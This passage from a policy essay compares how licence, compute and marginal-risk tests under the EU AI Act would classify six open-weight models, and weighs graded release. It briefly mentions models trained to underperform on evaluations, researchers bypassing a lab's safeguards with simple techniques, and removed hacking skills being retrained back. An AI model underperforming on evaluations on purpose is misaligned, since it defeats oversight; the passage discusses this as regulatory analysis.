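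The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to a marginal test. It lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for example by skipping the otherwise expected outside evaluation. The provider must know the reference model well, and that model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick tests, and the provider must know of no other difference that could be expected to raise the risk.

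The code's rule avoids most of the accumulation problem because it allows almost no increase in risk, and because a model that had lighter treatment can't simply serve as the next reference. It also keeps the model in the systemic-risk class and only reduces the developer's work. But open developers may find the rule hard to use. A hosted model that was acceptable with its safeguards in place is a doubtful reference for a model whose weights anyone can download, since publishing the weights could itself raise the risk.

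### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each works 44 weeks a year, the unit has about 1,600 person-weeks a year. Suppose a marginal-risk assessment that covers cyberattacks and biology and uses a defensible baseline takes six people ten weeks. The unit could then complete about 26 a year if it did nothing else. Epoch AI had counted at least 33 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025.

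The office could manage a shorter test for a few leading open models. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before its weights were due. They did this by running a small selection of tests on the hosted version, and they called the results preliminary. To do the same, the office would need developers to host a model before releasing its weights, or to give it the weights early.

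Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from developers, and it is usually thin, as six of the seven studies were incomplete. Until measurement improves, the burden of proof will decide more cases than the measurements will. Nearly every model would get relief if the AI Office had to prove that a release adds risk, and almost none would if the developer had to prove that it adds none.

Developers can object that nobody can prove a negative, and that a small laboratory can't pay for an eight-week trial. This is a good objection for models with modest abilities, where a quick comparison with models that evaluators have already examined should be enough. It is much weaker for a model that outperforms everything people can already download, because its developer knows the most about it and is the only one who can still withhold it. Barrett and colleagues apply the same principle when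 they ask each organisation to take on the risk assessment it has the best information and means to do.

Someone also has to check the developer's assessment of the added risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues were getting past those controls with simple techniques. Either Z.ai's tests had missed the weakness or the company had decided to accept it.

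The AI Office should choose the baseline for measuring added risk, whoever runs the tests. A developer that chose its own baseline would compare its model with the most capable closed model it could find, with that model's safeguards turned off, and conclude that its release added no risk.

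## How would each test classify the same models?

Even with an agreed baseline, a marginal-risk test would often classify a model differently from a licence test or a compute test. The table applies each test to six open-weight models as if it were the only rule. In the rows for these three tests, "relief" means the developer has neither the paperwork nor the safety duties. The marginal-risk row compares each model with the open-weight models already available to download when it was released. "Unsettled" means that public facts don't determine the outcome.

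The small model is Command R7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters from the Canadian company Cohere. Chae and colleagues describe Cohere's licence as a customised version of CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, with an added list of prohibited uses.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | Apertus 70B | Command R7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
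| Weights released | July 2024 | December 2024 | November 2026 | August 2025 | September 2025 | December 2024 |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | DeepSeek's own; MIT for the March 2025 update | Kimi K3 License (assumed) | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC with a use policy |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 (published) | 3.3 × 10^24 (estimated) | Probably above 10^25 (estimated) | 3 × 10^24 (estimated) | 6.7 × 10^24 (published) | Unknown, far below 10^25 |
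| Standing at release | Close to the best | Close to the best | Close to the best | Somewhat behind | Far behind | Far behind |
| Licence only | No relief | Unsettled; relief for the update | No relief | Relief | Relief | No relief |
| Compute only | No relief | Relief | Unsettled, probably no relief | Relief | Relief | Relief |
| Marginal risk only | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably relief | Probably relief | Probably relief |
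| The Act as it stands | Paperwork and safety duties | No safety duties; paperwork unsettled, none for the update | Paperwork; safety duties probable | Paperwork relief, no safety duties | Paperwork relief, no safety duties | Paperwork, no safety duties |

The last row leaves out the copyright policy and training summary, which every provider must produce. It also assumes that the Commission has not designated any of the models below the threshold.

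### How firm are these entries?

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that comes to

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

OpenAI may also have trained the model on text generated by its closed models, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If the closed model used 200 billion parameters for each token, it would have had to generate more than 17 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. That is more text than DeepSeek used to train V3, so the open model is very likely below the threshold.

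Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to place. It is a further-trained version of K3, and the *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion parameters in use for each token but no number of training tokens. A model of that size reaches the threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The company then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K3 would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.9 × 10^25 if trained on 30.5 trillion, which is over it.

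The announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, says that K3.1 Pro used substantially more compute after the main training run than K3 did. That compute also counts toward the threshold. Even on the lower estimate, an extra 3 or 4% would take the model over, so it is probably above. The AI Office can find out by asking the provider. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

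Whether K3.1 Pro crosses the threshold affects only Moonshot's safety duties. If the model has the same licence as K3, which requires some hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, Moonshot must provide the documentation either way.

DeepSeek released the first version of DeepSeek-V3 under its own licence, which forbids a list of uses, including any military use. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms, but a ban on all military use may be too broad. In March 2025 DeepSeek published an updated V3 under the permissive MIT licence, which clearly qualifies. The update was better at mathematics and programming than the original, so the more capable version has the stronger claim to relief under the licensing test.

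Most of the uncertainty is in the marginal-risk row. Llama 3.1 405B was well ahead of other downloadable models in July 2024. In Meta's own trials, it gave people no significant advantage over web search in planning chemical or biological attacks or in hacking, but small trials can easily miss a real effect. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 contains no such tests. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. Apertus and Command R7B were so far behind other downloadable models that they are unlikely to have added any risk.

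K3.1 Pro is the strongest of the six models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights and says this reduced the model's hacking skills. Outside testers would have to try training the skills back in to learn how much this achieved. They might find it fairly easy, because K3.1 Pro is still very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5, according to Kimi's own figures.

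### Where the tests disagree

gpt-oss and Apertus would probably qualify for relief under all three tests. The tests give different results for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the Act grants relief to V3, the more capable model, but not to Llama.

Moonshot's models follow the same pattern as V3. By the usual formula, K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and K2.5 about 5.9 × 10^24 in total. Both were below the threshold, yet both were among the leading open-weight models of their time. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives an improvement of about 2.5-fold in overall training efficiency over K2, which was released only a year earlier. If that is right, a model trained with K3's methods on 10^25 FLOP would be about as capable as one trained with K2's methods on 2.5 × 10^25.

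The Commission can designate models below the threshold one by one, but this works less well when several of the best open models are below it.

Anyone can now download a much better open model than Llama 3.1 405B, so removing every copy of Llama 3.1 would hardly change what criminals can do. Meta's safety duties mainly benefit companies that built products on the model.

The licence test and the compute test also give different results for Command R7B. Under the Act, Cohere has to write the technical file for this small model if it counts as a general-purpose model. It probably does, since a 7-billion-parameter model passes the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion training tokens. OpenAI doesn't have to write the file for gpt-oss, which is far more capable.

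This looks backwards only if the paperwork is supposed to depend on how dangerous a model is. If relief is a reward for giving a model away, Cohere doesn't qualify, because nobody may build a commercial product on Command R7B without Cohere's agreement. It is odd, though, that Cohere has to prepare information for product builders when few companies are allowed to build on the model.

A licence-only rule would also remove safety duties from many models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models have permissive licences.

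### Keeping the present sequence

No single test classifies all six models well, so the practical choice is between combinations of tests. The next table shows how four combinations classify Llama 3.1 405B and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V3 (MIT version) | Llama 3.1 405B | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present sequence | Paperwork relief, no safety duties | Paperwork and safety duties | Developers with efficient training methods | Developers of ageing models above the threshold |
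| Compute triggers tests, capability decides | Tests, then probably paperwork and safety duties | The same at release; only paperwork today | Meta, once newer models overtake Llama | DeepSeek; harmless projects that must run the tests |
| Licence decides paperwork, risk decides safety duties | Paperwork relief; safety duties depend on the risk test | Paperwork; safety duties depend on the risk test, probably none today | Developers of very capable models with open licences | Developers of risky models below 10^25 FLOP |
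| Graded release | Open download if tests allow | Open download if tests allow | Researchers who get access to models that developers would otherwise withhold | Start-ups that need their own copy of a restricted model |

The present sequence is the easiest combination to apply before release. DeepSeek and Meta could both have predicted their position before training began, except for the risk of designation and the doubt about DeepSeek's first licence.

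Developers have considerable room to game a compute threshold, because they can stop training just below it and make up the difference with better methods. Companies also have legitimate reasons to train efficiently, so the regulator can't tell a developer that is avoiding the rules from one that is saving money.

California uses a compute test but no licence test. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, like the EU, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that figure. The Act also covers models that a developer makes available for others to copy and modify, so developers get no relief for publishing the weights.

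The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents. The revenue test spares a university or a young company most of the work, whatever licence it uses, but a small company with a dangerous model also gets the lighter duties.

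None of the six models clearly falls under the California law, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that compute. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, although nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute its later training added. The California law therefore probably doesn't cover K3, the strongest open-weight model in the table, while the EU's threshold probably does. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the California law's definitions. The Commission must also amend the EU threshold when necessary, but it has no set schedule for reviewing it.

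### Compute triggers tests and capability decides

Under this rule, a developer would have to test any model that crossed a compute threshold, and whether the model entered the systemic-risk class would depend on the results. The threshold could then be much lower than 10^25, because a developer whose model was wrongly caught by it would only have to do some testing rather than meet the whole set of duties.

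If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss, Apertus, Llama 3.1 and K3.1 Pro would all have to take the tests. Command R7B almost certainly wouldn't, because it would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models when it came out in December 2024, so it would probably have entered the class then. Llama 3.1 would probably have entered in July 2024, but it would have left by now if the rule required yearly reassessment.

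The burden of testing falls mainly on developers of harmless, mid-sized models. The Apertus team would notice little difference, because it already tests every release candidate. For Olmo 3 32B, at about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the tests would be a new legal duty. The set of tests therefore has to be short and free to use, with a longer assessment only for models that score high on it. The AI Office's 36 evaluators couldn't run even the short tests for everyone, so developers would run them and the office would check a sample.

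A developer would know before training that it had to test its model, but it would not know the result until the model was nearly finished. Testing partly trained copies would give it some warning. This offers less certainty than a fixed threshold, but probably enough, because a developer trying to match the best models in the world should already expect that it might succeed.

Developers could try to game the tests by training a model to do badly on them. Testers can counter this by retraining a copy to do its best before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and by keeping some of the questions private. K3.1 Pro should pass a hacking test if Moonshot really removed its hacking skills and retraining doesn't bring them back, but it should fail if they return after a day of retraining.

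If the tests compared a model with the most advanced ones, as the Act does, a developer could also delay releasing its weights until a rival had a more advanced model. A fixed threshold for dangerous ability would remove the incentive to wait.

The Commission has done some of the groundwork. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published six studies in October 2025, covering compute thresholds, the use of safety benchmarks and a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk. But the rule would probably need new legislation. Under Article 51, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so lowering the threshold to 10^24 today would put Apertus straight into the systemic-risk class.

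Another legal question is whether the Act applies to models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Zhang Ying's article for the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A laboratory could therefore argue that it has no obligations for a model it is still testing. That argument is weaker if the laboratory has already announced a release date, but authorities need to defeat it for open-weight models, because testing them after release is too late.

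### A licence test for paperwork and a risk test for safety

Another option is to separate the two disputes completely. Documentation duties would depend on the licence, and safety duties would depend on the risk a model adds. An openly licensed model would then keep its documentation relief even if it were classed as posing systemic risk.

DeepSeek would then keep its relief for the MIT version of V3 whatever the result of the risk test. If V3 added a lot to the danger from existing open models, DeepSeek would also have to assess and reduce that risk. Meta would have to do the paperwork for Llama 3.1 because its licence doesn't qualify. Meta's safety duties for the model would have depended on the risk test at release, and today it would probably have none.

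The clearest beneficiary would be a company that publishes a very capable model on fully open terms. If OpenAI released a much stronger successor to gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, it would have safety duties but wouldn't need to write a separate guide for product builders who can inspect the model themselves. Moonshot could get the same relief for K3.1 Pro by dropping the hosting clause. It currently has no such incentive to drop the clause, because a model above the threshold gets no relief under any licence.

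Lawmakers could make the technical file part of the safety duties, so that the AI Office doesn't lose it for the models that worry it most. The licence would then decide only whether providers must give information to product builders and appoint an authorised representative.

A developer can check the licence condition long before release, but can predict the result of the risk test only if the baseline is fixed. The Commission would also need a way to decide who must take the risk test, because thousands of small models appear every week and nobody should have to prove that a 2-billion-parameter chatbot is harmless. Compute is the easiest filter to apply, so in practice this rule would use the same trigger as the previous one.

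Separating the licensing question from the risk question gives developers less reason to openwash, because a generous-looking licence would exempt them from some documentation but never from a safety assessment. A developer could still game the risk test by publishing frequent updates that each add a little risk, unless the Commission fixes the baseline or sets a ceiling.

### Graded release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues would attach conditions to the release itself. The more risk a model poses, the more restricted the access would be:

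- open download, which they expect to remain suitable for most models
- downloads for verified researchers only
- a sandbox, where people can work with the model but never receive the weights
- possibly no release, for models too dangerous for any of these

The idea of verified downloads comes from medicine, where databases such as the UK Biobank share health data only with approved researchers who meet security standards. Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, because agreeing on formal international standards takes too long.

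Özcan and colleagues' main evidence that voluntary choices don't work comes from mid-2025, when DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, did better than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures, so R1 may have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but nobody was required to find out before DeepSeek published it.

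If graded release had applied when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B came out, it would probably have allowed open downloads of both after testing, since neither is known to have crossed a serious danger line. Özcan and colleagues don't ask developers to withdraw existing models, so nothing would change for either one now. The scheme would affect K3.1 Pro more. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service for 12 days before publishing the weights, and under graded release the length of that stage would depend on test results rather than a date announced in advance.

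Researchers at recognised institutions would gain if developers shared models they now keep entirely private. A start-up in Tallinn would lose, because it needs its own copy to build a product and has no university to vouch for it. Independent researchers, who do much of the testing that defenders of open models value, could also be shut out.

A developer could plan its training without knowing which tier the model would fall into, but it could hardly plan a business, because few investors would fund a model that might end up in a sandbox. Clear thresholds published well in advance would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

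Verified downloads are also the easiest part of the scheme to defeat, because one dishonest or careless recipient can make a restricted model public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A sandbox avoids that danger but costs money for as long as people use the model. Özcan and colleagues think that developers who believe in openness should pay for the sandbox. A large company could, but a university that publishes its weights to avoid hosting the model would need a public supercomputing centre to run the sandbox.
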